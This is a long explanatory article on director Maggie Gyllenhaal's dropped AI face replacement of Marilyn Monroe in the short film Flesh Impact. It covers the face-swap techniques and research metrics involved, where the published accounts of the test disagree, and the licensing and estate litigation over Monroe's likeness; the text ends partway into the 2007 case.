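# Maggie Gyllenhaal's dropped AI version of Marilyn Monroe and George Clooney's warning about AI fakes

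## How AI puts one actor's face on another's performance

On 4 September 2026, at a forum on AI during the Venice Film Festival, the American director and actor Maggie Gyllenhaal said she had tried an AI version of Marilyn Monroe for her 17-minute film *Flesh Impact* and dropped it. "It fundamentally did not work," she said, according to CP24's *Director Maggie Gyllenhaal ditched AI for Marilyn Monroe film* (2026). Screen Daily reported that the actor George Clooney, speaking at the same forum, described AI videos of himself and Barack Obama having conversations that never took place. TechRadar's *I’ve seen AIs of me sitting with Obama talking about insane things* covers the same remark. Both speakers were talking about digital replicas, which are computer-made likenesses of a real, identifiable person's face, body or voice. Several techniques can produce them, and Gyllenhaal had tried only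 one.

### Three techniques that news reports run together

CP24 described what Gyllenhaal abandoned as "AI video-generation technology". A video generator is an AI model that makes video from text, pictures or other video. It can produce a whole scene, including the people, room and lighting, without a camera or an actor. Most AI video tools open to the public are video generators.

Gyllenhaal has described using AI to replace only the face. The team trained a model on Monroe and "we then put her face on Dakota's face", she said in remarks quoted in The A.V. Club's *Maggie Gyllenhaal tinkered with AI on her new Marilyn Monroe short film*. Dakota Johnson plays the young Monroe. In an interview, A Rabbit's Foot's *Flesh Impact*, Gyllenhaal likewise spoke of a Monroe face that could have "gone over" Johnson's. This technique, called face replacement, uses a trained model to put one person's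 face on another person's filmed performance, frame by frame. The body, gestures and timing remain the performer's, as do her expressions if the method works.

Altering an actor's own age, as one film did with Tom Hanks, is a close relative. Cheng, Hyde and colleagues (2026), in *MYSTIQUE*, a face-replacement method from Netflix and two American universities, show how close. Their model turns photos of a person into a block of numbers that stands for identity. They computed one block from photos of a person when young, another from photos taken decades later, and mixed the two:

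C(τ) = (1 − τ) · C_young + τ · C_old

As τ goes from 0 to 1, the face in a fixed picture ages gradually while the expression, head pose, hair and background stay close to the original. Given a stranger's photos, the same model performs face replacement. The difference is large for an actor, because making a face older or younger keeps its own expressions, whereas face replacement has to refit them to someone else's jaw and mouth.

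### From footage to finished frame

The work starts with footage of the face the audience is meant to see. Coverage matters more than quantity, because a model can only guess at what the pictures don't show. Cheng and colleagues gave their model between one and 24 photos of each person. A mole and a gap between two front teeth, both hidden in the first photo, appeared in the results once the model had three photos; one person's dimples appeared only with all 24. When the only photo was black and white, the model treated the lack of colour as part of the person's appearance, and adding two more photos fixed this. Anyone working from black-and-white films of the 1950s has to plan for the same problem.

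The model must then be trained, but no footage exists of Monroe giving Johnson's performance, so there is no correct answer to train it on. Researchers usually get around this by hiding the face in a photo and training the model to rebuild it from other photos of the same person. But the model can learn to copy any traces of the original face that remain in its input. In real use those traces belong to the performer, so her jawline, for example, survives under the new face, a problem researchers call identity leakage.

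A newer remedy is to create the missing pairs artificially. Developers use an older tool to put a stranger's face into a real video, then train the new model to turn the altered video back into the real one. *Preserving Source Video Realism* (2025), which presents a method for cinema footage, and *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) both use this approach. Because the model is always trained to produce the real video, it never learns to imitate the older tool's flaws.

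A production that needs a particular face can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on a small set of material, such as footage of one person. Some recent models, including MYSTIQUE, skip this step and instead take photos of the person as input each time they are used. Gyllenhaal spoke of training on Monroe, which suggests fine-tuning, but she didn't name the model and said only that it was not OpenAI's.

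The next step, on which everything else depends, is separating who a face is from what it is doing. MYSTIQUE uses four inputs to do this. The first is photos of the new face, which supply identity. The second is the expression in the performer's frame, recorded as 128 points placed on the face in three dimensions plus a summary of 512 numbers. The third is the light on the performer's face, and the fourth is the rest of the picture with the face cut out. *DreamID-V* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a video method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a 3D face model in building its training videos. It takes identity values from a photo of the new face and expression and pose values from each frame of the performance, then combines them to find where the new face's eyes, lips and jaw should sit.

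Most current methods then render the image by diffusion. The model starts from random noise and removes it in steps, guided at each step by the inputs just described. MYSTIQUE takes 28 steps to make a picture. Luo and colleagues' system takes four, which lets it run at about 21 frames a second on one consumer graphics card.

The rendered face must then fit into the original frame. A mask marks which pixels the model may change, and a feathered edge blends the new face into the original picture without a visible seam. Cheng and colleagues restore everything outside the mask, including the hair, at every step, so the performer still needs the right hair or a wig on set.

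Artists correct the errors the software leaves. Even in a research test of 240 pictures, Cheng and colleagues corrected 21 masks by hand where the software had marked too much or too little, and they expect film crews to do the same by tracing outlines. When Rob Bredow of the effects company Industrial Light & Magic spoke to Fortune (2022), he preferred "face swap" to "deep fakes" because the algorithm was one tool among many. Long takes need extra work to keep the new face from drifting, and *Preserving Source Video Realism* describes fixing the face in selected keyframes and then joining the stretches between them.

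### From two decoders to diffusion

The design that made face replacement famous was simpler. It had one encoder, a network that compresses a picture of a face into a short code, and two decoders, each of which learned to draw one person from that code. Because both people's pictures passed through the same encoder, the code captured features common to both, such as a turned head, an open mouth, or light from the left. To replace a face, the user encoded a frame of person A and decoded it with person B's decoder. Luo and colleagues note in their history of the field that this design needed new training for every pair of people.

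Later systems dropped the pairing. They took a numerical fingerprint of the new face from face-recognition software and injected it into the performer's picture, which worked for anyone but usually changed only the inner face. The diffusion methods that followed take two approaches. One removes the performer's face entirely and rebuilds it from the new identity and a description of expression, pose and light, so it loses any detail the description leaves out. The other, used by the 2025 and 2026 video systems discussed here, keeps the whole performance as a reference. This preserves more fine detail, but also more of the performer's own face, which interferes with the new one.

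### How researchers score the result

The standard way to measure likeness is with face-recognition software, usually a model called ArcFace, which turns each face into a list of numbers. The score is the cosine of the angle between two faces' lists, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 for unrelated people. In the test by Cheng and colleagues, a genuine photo of a person scored 0.677 against other photos of that person, and a photo of somebody else scored 0.011.

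Expression error is the difference between the facial expression in the result and the one in the performer's original frame. Cheng and colleagues use software that rates each face on how pleasant the emotion looks (valence) and how intense it is (arousal). They plot each pair of ratings as a point and measure the distance between the two points. Other researchers fit a 3D model to each face and compare the models' expression values. Pose error is the angle between the two head positions, in degrees.

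Steadiness can be measured only in video. Guo and colleagues measure how much the likeness score varies from frame to frame. This variation looks like flicker on screen. Their own method's score varied by 0.0029, compared with 0.0191 for REFace, an older method that treats every frame as a separate picture. Most video papers, including *VFace* (2026), also report the Fréchet Video Distance, which compares the overall statistics of the output with those of real video.

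The main results of Cheng and colleagues cover nine methods on 240 still pictures. Here they are in order of likeness.

| Method | Likeness (higher is closer) | Expression error (lower is better) | Pose error, degrees | Lighting match (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceDancer | 0.394 | 0.205 | 2.38 | 0.96 |
| BlendFace | 0.487 | 0.231 | 4.42 | 0.90 |
| SimSwap | 0.500 | 0.243 | 2.03 | 0.96 |
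| Face-Adapter | 0.501 | 0.332 | 4.38 | 0.83 |
| HifiFace | 0.528 | 0.345 | 3.14 | 0.90 |
| GHOST | 0.548 | 0.337 | 4.60 | 0.93 |
| DreamID-V | 0.550 | 0.372 | 7.52 | 0.52 |
| MYSTIQUE | 0.601 | 0.253 | 3.99 | 0.83 |
| InSwapper | 0.715 | 0.258 | 2.70 | 0.93 |

DreamID-V is a video model but was given only a frozen frame and one photo here, so its results are probably worse than it can achieve. InSwapper's 0.715 should be read with even more caution, because it is higher than a real photo's score and InSwapper relies on recognition software of nearly the same kind as the scoring software. Human raters who compared InSwapper with MYSTIQUE chose MYSTIQUE's picture as the better likeness 98% of the time. Human ratings are imperfect too. Raters preferred the likeness from a general OpenAI image model to MYSTIQUE's in 63% of trials, although the OpenAI model scored only 0.414, and their answers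 on likeness tended to follow their answers on realism.

### Does a closer likeness cost expression?

*VFace* calls balancing identity against pose and expression "a critical trade-off". In the first seven rows of the table, expression error mostly rises with likeness, but the two methods with the highest likeness don't follow this pattern.

Comparing different methods is a poor test of the trade-off between likeness and expression, though, because the methods differ in many ways at once. MYSTIQUE allows a cleaner test within one model, since its users can set the strength of each input separately, and the trade-off does appear there. At each step, the model predicts the picture with and without an input, and the strength setting scales the difference between the two predictions. Raising the identity setting from 4 to 6 increased likeness from 0.601 to 0.615, but it also increased expression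 error from 0.253 to 0.266. At 12, the error reached 0.281 and likeness slipped back to 0.608. Raising the expression setting to 12 instead cut the error to 0.236 but lowered likeness to 0.544.

Luo and colleagues found a bigger effect in video. When they added a training signal that rewards likeness, the likeness score rose from 0.241 to 0.573, and expression error, measured on a different scale, grew by a quarter, from 2.014 to 2.526. Some of that added error was to be expected, because at 0.241 the model had hardly replaced the face, and an unaltered face keeps its expression. Guo and colleagues make the same point about a rival method, CanonSwap, which preserves performances well largely because it changes so little.

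Likeness can also improve without making expressions less accurate. Training on manufactured pairs raised the likeness score of Guo and colleagues' method from 0.510 to 0.659, while its expression error barely changed (2.432 and 2.430). With 24 photos instead of one, InSwapper's score rose from 0.606 to 0.715 and its expression error fell slightly.

A deeper problem is that the software used to compare expressions also picks up differences between faces. Cheng and colleagues rendered pairs of different digital characters with the same expression, pose and light, and the software still reported an average expression difference of 0.263, more than the 0.253 they measured for their own method. A flawless replacement would therefore score badly because it shows a different person, while a method that leaves most of the performer's face in place scores better. Pushing a given model towards likeness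 does seem to lose some expression, but these scores can't establish how much.

### A half-suppressed smile

Suppose a performer starts to smile and stops herself. For perhaps half a second, the corners of her mouth lift while her lips press together, her cheeks rise a little, and her eyes narrow. An audience notices her effort to hide the smile as much as the smile itself.

The first risk is that the available footage of the new face may lack an expression the performance needs. If every shot shows either a full smile or none, the model has to generate a restrained smile without an example. Cheng and colleagues saw one older person's smile wrinkles deepen in the generated face as they added photos. With fewer photos, the generated smile had smoother skin than the person's real one.

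The encoding of expression is a tighter bottleneck. In a suppressed smile, the lift and the press pull in opposite directions, and the 128 points and 512 numbers have to capture both. If the press is lost, the result is a weak, contented smile, which changes the performance. Training may add to the loss. Cheng and colleagues randomly warped the outline of the performer's face by up to 12% in training so that the model would not copy her face shape. But a slightly raised cheek also changes the outline, so the model may learn to ignore that too. The measured harm was small (expression error rose from 0.248 to 0.256), but that is an average over whole faces and could hide the loss of the small movements in a suppressed smile.

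Published tests tend to use strong expressions, so they offer little reassurance about subtle ones. Cheng and colleagues, for example, used frames of actors showing emotions at full intensity, chosen because software recognised them clearly. After replacement, the software detected the same emotion in 68% of MYSTIQUE's results and in 35% to 54% for three other methods. If even MYSTIQUE's results register as a different emotion about a third of the time, a half-hidden emotion is probably at greater risk.

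Even if the signal gets through the encoder, rendering can still blur it. A faint smile shows mostly as shading in the crease beside the mouth, and MYSTIQUE's lighting input sometimes over-exposes the face and hides fine texture. Its standard version also draws the face crop at only 256 pixels a side, while a 512-pixel version shows individual teeth. An artist who notices the loss can turn up the expression setting, but at a setting of 12, a squint in one test picture came out stronger than the performer's own. The same adjustment may make a suppressed smile no longer look suppressed.

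MYSTIQUE processes each image separately, so it doesn't track how a smile starts and is then held back. Video models do take neighbouring frames into account, but the smoothing that removes flicker could in principle flatten a movement lasting a dozen frames. Blending does less damage because the mouth sits well inside the mask. At the end, an artist can still repaint the crease or restore part of the original frame, provided that somebody has compared the two shots and noticed what is missing. The scores won't reveal the loss, because half a second barely changes an average over a whole shot, and a restrained smile and a mild one can have nearly the same valence and arousal.

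### What "licensed AI" can mean

Gyllenhaal told the forum that the team used "licensable AI", trained on Monroe films "that we had licensed". The more usual term is "licensed AI", which means a model or training set whose makers have permission to use the material.

A claim that an AI model is "licensed" can cover the data used to train the base model, the large general model that supplies the knowledge of how faces, cloth and light behave. The company Moonvalley markets its video generator, Marey, on this claim. *Hollywood’s Current Debate*, Venice Production Bridge's listing for a panel that Moonvalley hosted, describes Marey as "trained exclusively on licensed data". The claim can instead cover only the fine-tuning, where a studio licenses a few films, trains an existing model further on them, and calls the result licensed regardless of what went into the base model. A production can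 also use licensed data for both stages.

A handful of films is too little data to train a modern diffusion model, though the old design with two decoders could, in principle, work with footage of just the two people. MYSTIQUE, for example, runs on FLUX.2, an image model from Black Forest Labs. Its identity encoder starts from a network trained on LAION-2B, a collection of some two billion captioned images from the web. It also draws on face photos of about 30,000 people and tens of thousands of pictures from a commercial image generator. A studio that fine-tuned such a model on fully licensed films would have cleared the rights only to the footage it added.

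Gyllenhaal's statements about licensing clearly apply to the fine-tuning. "Licensable AI" sounds like a claim about the base model too, and she used a similar phrase, "licensable work using things we'd licensed", in her interview with A Rabbit's Foot. But without the model's name, nobody outside the production can check what the model's makers had permission to use.

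## Flesh Impact: how the AI Monroe was commissioned, tried and dropped

The AI face that Gyllenhaal dropped was the second AI Monroe in the history of *Flesh Impact*. The advertising agency Innocean had made the first, and the film grew out of it. Genesis, a Korean luxury car brand, was preparing to launch an SUV with an unusual way of getting in and out, and its American arm wanted a campaign about famous arrivals. Amy Marentic, the chief marketing officer of Genesis Motor America, described how the idea arose in Marketing Brew's *Inside Genesis Motor America’s brand film about Marilyn Monroe* in August. Her team asked one another whom they would most like to see step out of the vehicle, and Innocean then made an AI video of Monroe doing so. "We all got goosebumps," Marentic said.

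### From a car door to a script

Genesis took the idea to Authentic Brands Group, the company that owns Monroe's estate, and learned that a project could coincide with celebrations of her 100th birthday in June 2026. The estate approved the project. Marentic said she didn't want people to think Genesis was using Monroe to sell a vehicle. She called the film a gift to an actress who had badly wanted serious work and seldom got it. It is still a brand film, which a company commissions to promote itself or a product, and the SUV has a part in the plot.

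Genesis wanted a woman to direct and quickly settled on Gyllenhaal, who was then editing her second feature, *The Bride!*. She asked for a weekend to think, according to Bahr's Associated Press report *At Venice, Ellen Burstyn reflects on playing Marilyn Monroe* (2026). Her accounts of how much Monroe interested her at that point differ. In Genesis's press release *First Look Images Unveiled for "Flesh Impact"* (2026), she says that Monroe has always fascinated her. But she told A Rabbit's Foot that she "really wasn't particularly interested in her", and her director's statement on the festival's English page for the film says she had known little about Monroe. The less flattering version is probably true. It also seems sensible to trust Gyllenhaal's interviews over the sponsor's publicity where they differ on AI.

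Marentic said that the idea and the script were Gyllenhaal's alone. Tracy (2026), in *Maggie Gyllenhaal Gives Marilyn Monroe Her Next Act*, reports that Gyllenhaal wrote the script in a week and that about 95% of it reached the finished film. Monroe, now 100 and played by the 93-year-old Ellen Burstyn, walks unannounced into a small New York theatre to audition for a role written for a beautiful 25-year-old. The play's director (Peter Sarsgaard) points out the difficulty but lets her go on. She performs a monologue from Tennessee Williams's *Orpheus Descending* and talks about her life, and Dakota Johnson plays the younger Monroe in brief flashbacks. Gyllenhaal told A Rabbit's Foot that most of the stories Monroe tells are real, and that the quotations are too.

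Monroe arrives at the theatre in the new SUV, the Genesis GV90, and later has to interrupt her audition because of a problem charging it. So a version of Innocean's scene reached the screen, with a living actress instead of the AI figure.

Half of the film shows Monroe at 100. She died at 36, so nobody knows what she would have looked like in old age, and Gyllenhaal said this freed her from worrying about imitation. The flashbacks were harder, because Monroe's face in her thirties is among the most familiar of the twentieth century. Gyllenhaal almost didn't offer Johnson the part because she didn't think Johnson looked like Monroe. She changed her mind by thinking back to her first feature, *The Lost Daughter*, in which Jessie Buckley and Olivia Colman play the same woman without resembling each other. She reasoned that an audience that would accept that casting would also accept Johnson.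 She hasn't said whether she was already sure of this when the AI test began or whether the test helped convince her.

### The test, as far as anyone has described it

At the Venice forum, Gyllenhaal said the request for AI came from "the people who commissioned this project from me". She told A Rabbit's Foot that they wanted a version of the film in which Monroe would look just as she had in her thirties. She did not name them. The A.V. Club took them to be Genesis Motor America, which is the natural reading. They could also be Innocean, which made the original clip and has two staff members among the film's producers.

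Little is known about the method except that it used licensed Monroe films and laid her face over Johnson's. Gyllenhaal spoke only of Monroe in her thirties, so the test seems not to have involved Burstyn, and a model would have had no footage of Monroe at 100 to learn from anyway. Gyllenhaal gave no date for the test, but it seems to have come after Johnson had played at least some of the role on camera, because she compared the AI version with what Johnson was doing.

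As of early December 2026, neither Gyllenhaal nor Genesis appears to have named the AI model or the company that supplied it, or said which films they licensed, how much footage they used, how many shots they processed or what it cost. The A.V. Club mentions *Some Like It Hot* and *Niagara*, but only as examples of what the licensed films might have been. Gyllenhaal said that *Bus Stop* surprised her when she was preparing to direct, and that she also watched *The Misfits*, but this doesn't show that either film was used to train the model. The festival's English page credits Tara DeMarco with visual effects and lists no AI company. Genesis's July press release names the production designer, the costume designer and the editor but doesn't mention AI.

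Of these gaps, the name of the model matters most, because a failure with a weak model would be poor evidence about other models. The cost and the number of shots would show how serious the attempt was. The choice of films would affect quality, because black-and-white films such as *Some Like It Hot* and *The Misfits* can mislead a model about colour.

### Venice and Busan

Gyllenhaal made the test public three days before the premiere, at a symposium called The Future of Creativity. Finch & Partners and the talent agency CAA (Creative Artists Agency) hosted the event. Alberto Barbera, the festival's artistic director, opened it, and the journalist Emily Maitlis moderated the panels. According to Screen Daily (2026), the speakers included George Clooney, the directors Giuseppe Tornatore and Shannon Murphy, the composer Alexandre Desplat, the producer Lorenzo Mieli, and Darren Walker, who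 runs the production company Anonymous Content. Speakers from outside film included the artist Marc Quinn; Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal; and Cardinal José Tolentino de Mendonça, the Vatican's head of culture and education.

CAA represents performers, and many of the speakers earn their living from films made in the usual way, so a story about AI failing was likely to be well received. Even so, several panellists brought up advances in medical research, and others said that AI could give a chance to young film-makers who lack money and equipment. The panellists were warier of its use in creative work. Clooney predicted heavy job losses in film, but AI fakes worried him more.

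Gyllenhaal described the test as part of an argument about collaboration. She said she finds the life in a film by working with her actors, cinematographer, production designer and gaffer (the head of the lighting crew). She gave Buckley's acting in *The Bride!* as an example of something no machine could replicate, because it depends on how Buckley responds to the people around her. CP24 reported her saying that someone she respects had asked her to consider persuading actors who trust her to hand over their likenesses for a film, an idea she found entirely foreign to how she works. She also cited environmental objections to AI and warned that cheap AI films would drive out more expensive ones. Her account of the test has to be read with these strong views in mind.

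*Flesh Impact* premiered out of competition on Monday 7 September, while Gyllenhaal was chairing the competition jury. The festival gave Burstyn a career award at the premiere, as La Biennale di Venezia's *Ellen Burstyn Golden Lion for Lifetime Achievement* (2026) had announced.

In early October Gyllenhaal took the film to its Asian premiere at the Busan International Film Festival in South Korea, the sponsor's home country. Lee Ja-yeon and Kim Min-se (2026) covered her public talk there for the Korean film magazine Cine21. The title comes from a phrase by the director Billy Wilder, who had worked with Monroe and found her screen presence so physical that viewers felt they could touch her. Gyllenhaal said she felt that urge too, then asked what harm it does to the person everybody wants to touch. She also spoke of how the public "consumes" actresses, something she believed she had survived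 and Monroe had not. IANS's *Maggie Gyllenhaal criticises directors who suppress collaborators, aren't open to ideas* (2026) covers a press conference where she spoke again about the value of drawing on everyone on set. No new detail about the AI test seems to have come out of Busan.

### Where the accounts disagree

The smallest disagreement among the sources is about the film's length. The festival's English page lists it as 22 minutes, but the festival's Italian page, the Associated Press, Marketing Brew and nearly every other source say 17. The version audiences saw almost certainly ran 17 minutes. The 22-minute figure may come from an earlier cut or be a mistake, and no evidence connects the extra five minutes with the AI version.

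A more important discrepancy is over who dropped the AI version. The A.V. Club (quoting Variety), Screen Daily and CP24 all quote Gyllenhaal as saying "I threw it away", while TechRadar has "they threw it away". If "they" is correct, the sponsor or the AI supplier might have ended the experiment, and the story would no longer be about a director's judgement. Three outlets against one is decent evidence for "I", though some of them could have worked from the same recording or transcript. TechRadar also cuts the quotation short after "All the reasons we decided to make this project to begin with", which makes the reasons sound like praise for Johnson. In the fuller version, Gyllenhaal says the AI version had "killed off" those reasons. "I" also fits better with her interview in A Rabbit's Foot, where she describes the decision as her own throughout.

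Genesis asked for an AI face, or allowed someone else to ask, but then accepted a film without one, so the commissioners' request was never a condition.

Gyllenhaal's accounts leave it unclear how fair a trial she gave the AI Monroe. At the forum she said "we worked hard at it" and that she threw the result away "in the end". But she told A Rabbit's Foot that the problem was clear to her "pretty much immediately", and admitted, "I never really thought it was going to work". Both accounts can be true. The hard work may have gone into licensing the films and training the model before there was anything to look at, or she could have seen the problem on the first day and still let the team spend weeks trying to fix it. Without dates or a count of the versions the team tried, it's impossible to say whether she gave the tool every chance or rejected it quickly.

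In August, Marentic acknowledged that the sponsor had used AI to brainstorm, but told Marketing Brew that its creative work is made by real people and that using real people for this film was important to the brand. Two or three weeks later, Gyllenhaal revealed that her commissioners had asked for AI. The two statements don't strictly conflict. Johnson would have acted every scene in either version, and by August the film had its final form, with her own face in it. Marentic may also have been describing a principle that the company adopted only after the test failed. Still, a reader of the August article would not have guessed that anyone had tried to cover the lead actress's face with a computer-made one. Gyllenhaal is the better witness on whether somebody on the commissioning side wanted AI, because she was the person they asked and had nothing obvious to gain by embarrassing the company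 that had paid for her film.

Marentic's account is imprecise on at least one other point. She said that Burstyn had met Monroe, but Bahr, who interviewed Burstyn, writes that the two never met, although Monroe once nodded to Burstyn in a nightclub.

### What "did not work" could mean

"It fundamentally did not work" could describe three different failures. The picture may have looked wrong, with a face that flickered, sat badly on Johnson's head or didn't look enough like Monroe. It may have looked convincing but hidden Johnson's acting. Or it may have turned out as its makers hoped but been wrong for this film, because an exact likeness defeated the purpose. The difference matters for any lesson about AI, because better software would fix the first problem and could perhaps fix the second, but wouldn't fix the third.

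There is little evidence that the footage looked bad. Gyllenhaal mentions no flicker, seams, strange eyes or poor resemblance in any of her published remarks. A director can easily say that a picture is bad, but on both occasions she talked about something else. The A.V. Club writes of "an uncanny mimic lacquered over a human face", but that is the writer's general opinion of AI in films, not a description of this footage. Technical problems would still not be surprising, since Gyllenhaal didn't think the two women looked alike. Her word "alive" also leaves some room for them, because people often find a slightly faulty digital face lifeless without being able to say why.

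At the forum, Gyllenhaal said she threw the AI version away because what was coming through in Johnson's performance was "so much more moving, human, alive". In the interview, she said the project's value lay in what Johnson was doing and added, "I was seeing in her eyes an imagined human being." Both remarks describe something in the original footage that was missing, or fainter, under the new face. The tests by Cheng and colleagues make this plausible, because even strong emotions often registered as different ones after face replacement, and Johnson was presumably playing something quieter.

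However, Gyllenhaal had cast and directed Johnson and grown attached to her performance, and most directors would prefer such a performance to an altered copy of it. A fair comparison would need viewers who had seen neither version beforehand, and there is no sign that anyone arranged one.

In the interview she also argued, more radically, that the likeness was at odds with the film. She wanted to "break through a kind of iconic performance" and imagine Monroe's private inner life, and to do that, she said, "I couldn't put a machine over her face". She called the film the opposite of an imitation. Her other choices fit this aim. Neither Burstyn nor Johnson wears Monroe's trademark red lipstick, as Selina Sondermann notes in her review for The Upcoming (2026). In Busan, Gyllenhaal recalled that the original brief was to let Monroe act in a way she hadn't fully been able to in life, and concluded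 that "I needed a great actress in order to do that". A sponsor could have taken the same brief as a reason to put Monroe's own face on the screen.

She did keep some resemblance, however. Johnson is a peroxide blonde in the film, which helps the audience recognise who she is playing.

Andrew Dominik's *Blonde* suggests that closeness to Monroe's famous image can be a problem even without AI. The feature, in which a living actress played Monroe, premiered at Venice four years before *Flesh Impact*. Film Comment's critic objected that the private Monroe looked and behaved much like the public one, and that this ruined the film's claim to be about the woman behind the image. For anyone who knew Monroe well, the critic wrote, "there is only image here, no insight."

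Gyllenhaal's argument can be taken one step further, though what follows is an inference and not something she has said. The model learned Monroe's face from her films, which record the very performance that *Flesh Impact* was meant to look behind. Burstyn told Bahr that Monroe "created the whole concept of Marilyn Monroe and played it". A model trained on the films would learn the face of that invented Marilyn, as make-up artists and studio lighting presented it. Where the script needed a look that Monroe never gave a film camera, the model would have to build it out of looks that she did. This would also explain why Innocean's clip succeeded and the later test failed, since the clip showed only the public Monroe, a glamorous woman getting out of an expensive car.

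Gyllenhaal's own comments weaken this inference. She had been interested in the humanity that came "through the cracks" in every role in Monroe's films, the sadness and the real humour. If she could see it there, it was in the training material too. And since the expressions were to come from Johnson, the polish of the old films may have affected the result, but it wouldn't by itself have prevented her from expressing a private thought.

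"If it had worked, I would have been in an ethical bind," Gyllenhaal said, and she said that the idea had sounded like magic. She could evidently imagine it succeeding, so she can't have believed all along that an exact likeness could never serve this film. The clash with the film's purpose therefore can't be the whole explanation. Something in the footage must have disappointed her too, and her own words suggest it was the loss of Johnson's acting. The clash would then explain why she was so ready to stop instead of asking for a better version.

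She didn't say what the bind would have been. Perhaps the AI would have made the film stronger, but she dislikes its environmental impact and its effect on jobs. Perhaps she was thinking of Monroe, who could not agree to the scenes, or of Johnson, whose face the audience would never have seen. Licences for the films and the estate's approval would not have settled any of these worries. The failure was also convenient for her, since it spared her the choice. That doesn't make her account false, but it is a reason to want someone else's opinion of the footage.

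### What reviewers made of Johnson

Reviewers saw only the finished film, so they can't supply that opinion, but they can judge whether Johnson's performance was as strong as Gyllenhaal suggests. The two reviews that address this are lukewarm. Lida Bach, who gives the film three stars in Cineccentric's *Flesh Impact (short film)* (2026), writes that Johnson "does a good job but never comes close to Burstyn". For Bach, Burstyn is the real centre of the film and embodies Monroe "despite all physical differences". Sondermann says less about Johnson, but approves of what she sees as a deliberate decision to dwell on Burstyn rather than the younger Monroe.

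Neither critic complains that Johnson doesn't look like Monroe. This only weakly supports Gyllenhaal's view that resemblance didn't matter, because the film spends most of its time with a Monroe nobody has ever seen, and the flashbacks matter less than they would in a conventional biography. The AI face would have appeared in the shorter part of a short film, and neither review suggests that the film's success depended on that part. The reviews also don't confirm that Johnson was extraordinary, but Gyllenhaal claimed only that Johnson's own face was far better than the AI version, which could be true even if the performance was merely good.

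### Does the case show the limits of AI video?

The news agency AFP concluded, in a report carried by CP24, that Gyllenhaal's statement "underlines the current limitations of AI video technology", but the evidence supports a much narrower claim.

The report wrongly treats face replacement as video generation. TechRadar's interpretation, that AI could not replicate the nuances of human performance and emotion, has a similar flaw. Johnson had already given the performance, and the model only had to preserve it. That is a smaller task than generating an actor from nothing, but flaws can be easier to spot because the director can compare every result with the original shot.

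The case is also a single trial with an unnamed model, and the only person who has judged it publicly expected it to fail. To the extent that an exact likeness was wrong for the film, even a perfect model would have failed, because the problem was one of taste and purpose.

The case is still some evidence that face replacement in 2026 could not reliably carry intimate acting across to another person's features. The production had a car company's backing, licensed footage of the star and a professional actress underneath the new face, yet its director preferred the unaltered footage. How strong this evidence is depends on facts that the production has not disclosed, above all which model it used.

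Other directors came to different conclusions about AI that autumn. The Chinese director Jia Zhangke used it to revive scenes from his earlier films, including the collapsing building in *Still Life*, Lee Gyu-hee (2026) writes in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo. An AI-generated Jia looks on, and at one point two of them sit side by side and talk. In December, the Seoul Independent Film Festival was showing seven AI films by established Korean directors, including Lee Myung-se. Lee Yu-chae and Kim Jeong-eun (2026) reported in Cine21 on how these films were made. According to the headline, the characters were made with the video generator Seedance 2.5, the dialogue with Kling and the sound effects with ElevenLabs.

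So experienced film-makers now find AI video good enough to put their names to, which counts against a general claim that the technology isn't ready for cinema. It is weaker evidence about what Gyllenhaal tried, because Jia chose to copy himself, in scenes where an audience can enjoy knowing that the figure is artificial. For *Flesh Impact* to work, viewers had to forget the technique and believe in a dead woman's private feelings, shown on a face they already knew from her films.

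## Who owns Marilyn Monroe's face

If Gyllenhaal had kept the AI face, the production would have relied on permission from two owners. Film studios hold the copyright in the films used to train the model on Monroe's face. Her estate sells permission to use her likeness, which normally rests on a right of publicity, a legal right to control commercial use of a person's name, face or voice. That right survives death in some places, but the estate lost when it claimed the right for Monroe in court.

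### What the film's makers licensed

Copyright covers particular recordings, not the face in them. Monroe made most of her films for 20th Century Fox, whose library Disney bought in 2019. *Some Like It Hot* and *The Misfits* were United Artists releases, which Amazon acquired with MGM in 2022. In *Marilyn Monroe's Image is Cast Into the Public Domain* (2012), the law professor Tyler Ochoa points out that anyone who wants to reproduce a specific photograph or film of Monroe must deal with its copyright owner, whatever happens to her publicity rights. He was writing long before AI replicas, but training a model also begins with copying the footage. Nobody has said which studio licensed the films to Gyllenhaal's team, or whether the licence expressly allowed AI training, which is a different use from showing a clip.

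Even less is known about the estate's permission. Genesis described the film as made with the "blessings" of Authentic Brands Group, and Marketing Brew wrote of the estate's "approval". Those words don't show what Genesis paid, if anything, or whether the agreement covered an AI version of Monroe's face. Genesis approached the estate only after seeing Innocean's AI clip, so Innocean seems to have made that first AI version of her without asking the estate.

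Authentic is the majority owner of Monroe's estate, according to The Marilyn Report's *Marilyn Takes a Trip to Color Street* (2026). Its partners for Monroe's centenary year sold nail strips, caviar with a red mother-of-pearl spoon, and Brooks Brothers boxer shorts printed with red lips.

### A home in New York

Monroe signed her will in January 1961 and died on 5 August 1962. The will didn't mention publicity rights, because none of the states later involved recognised such a right after death. After a few specific gifts, it left $40,000 of what remained to her secretary, a quarter of the rest to her psychiatrist, Marianne Kris, and everything else to her acting teacher, Lee Strasberg. Strasberg's share passed in 1982 to his widow, Anna, who had never met Monroe. Kris left hers to a children's therapy clinic in London.

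Monroe had kept an apartment and staff in New York, but she had also bought a house in Los Angeles, where she died. The law allows a person only one domicile, or permanent legal home, and her executor, Aaron Frosch, told the California tax authorities that hers was New York. The judgment by Wardlaw (2012) in *Milton H. Greene Archives, Inc. v. Marilyn Monroe LLC* describes his evidence. The estate's California lawyer urged Frosch to "build as strong a case as possible", and Frosch sent sworn statements from a close friend, the housekeeper, the secretary and the publicist. The publicist swore that Monroe had bought the house only because she disliked hotels. California accepted the claim, and the estate paid the state $777.63 in inheritance tax.

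In 1992 a woman who said she was Monroe's daughter sued for half the estate. California law might have allowed her claim, but New York law allowed such claims only from children born after the will was written. Anna Strasberg, for the estate, again argued that Monroe had lived in New York, and won.

California created a right of publicity after death in 1984. Indiana followed in 1994, largely at the urging of CMG Worldwide, a local celebrity marketing firm, but New York passed no such law at the time. CMG became the Monroe estate's licensing agent, and an opposing lawyer in the later litigation put its Monroe income at $7 million for 2007, according to Selling Stock's *Marilyn Monroe Estate Loses Second Right-of-Publicity Case*.

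### Shaw, 2007

In 2005 CMG and the estate's company, Marilyn Monroe LLC, began suing the heirs and companies of photographers who had taken famous pictures of Monroe. The defendants owned the copyrights, but CMG and the estate argued that selling the pictures on merchandise also required permission to use her face.

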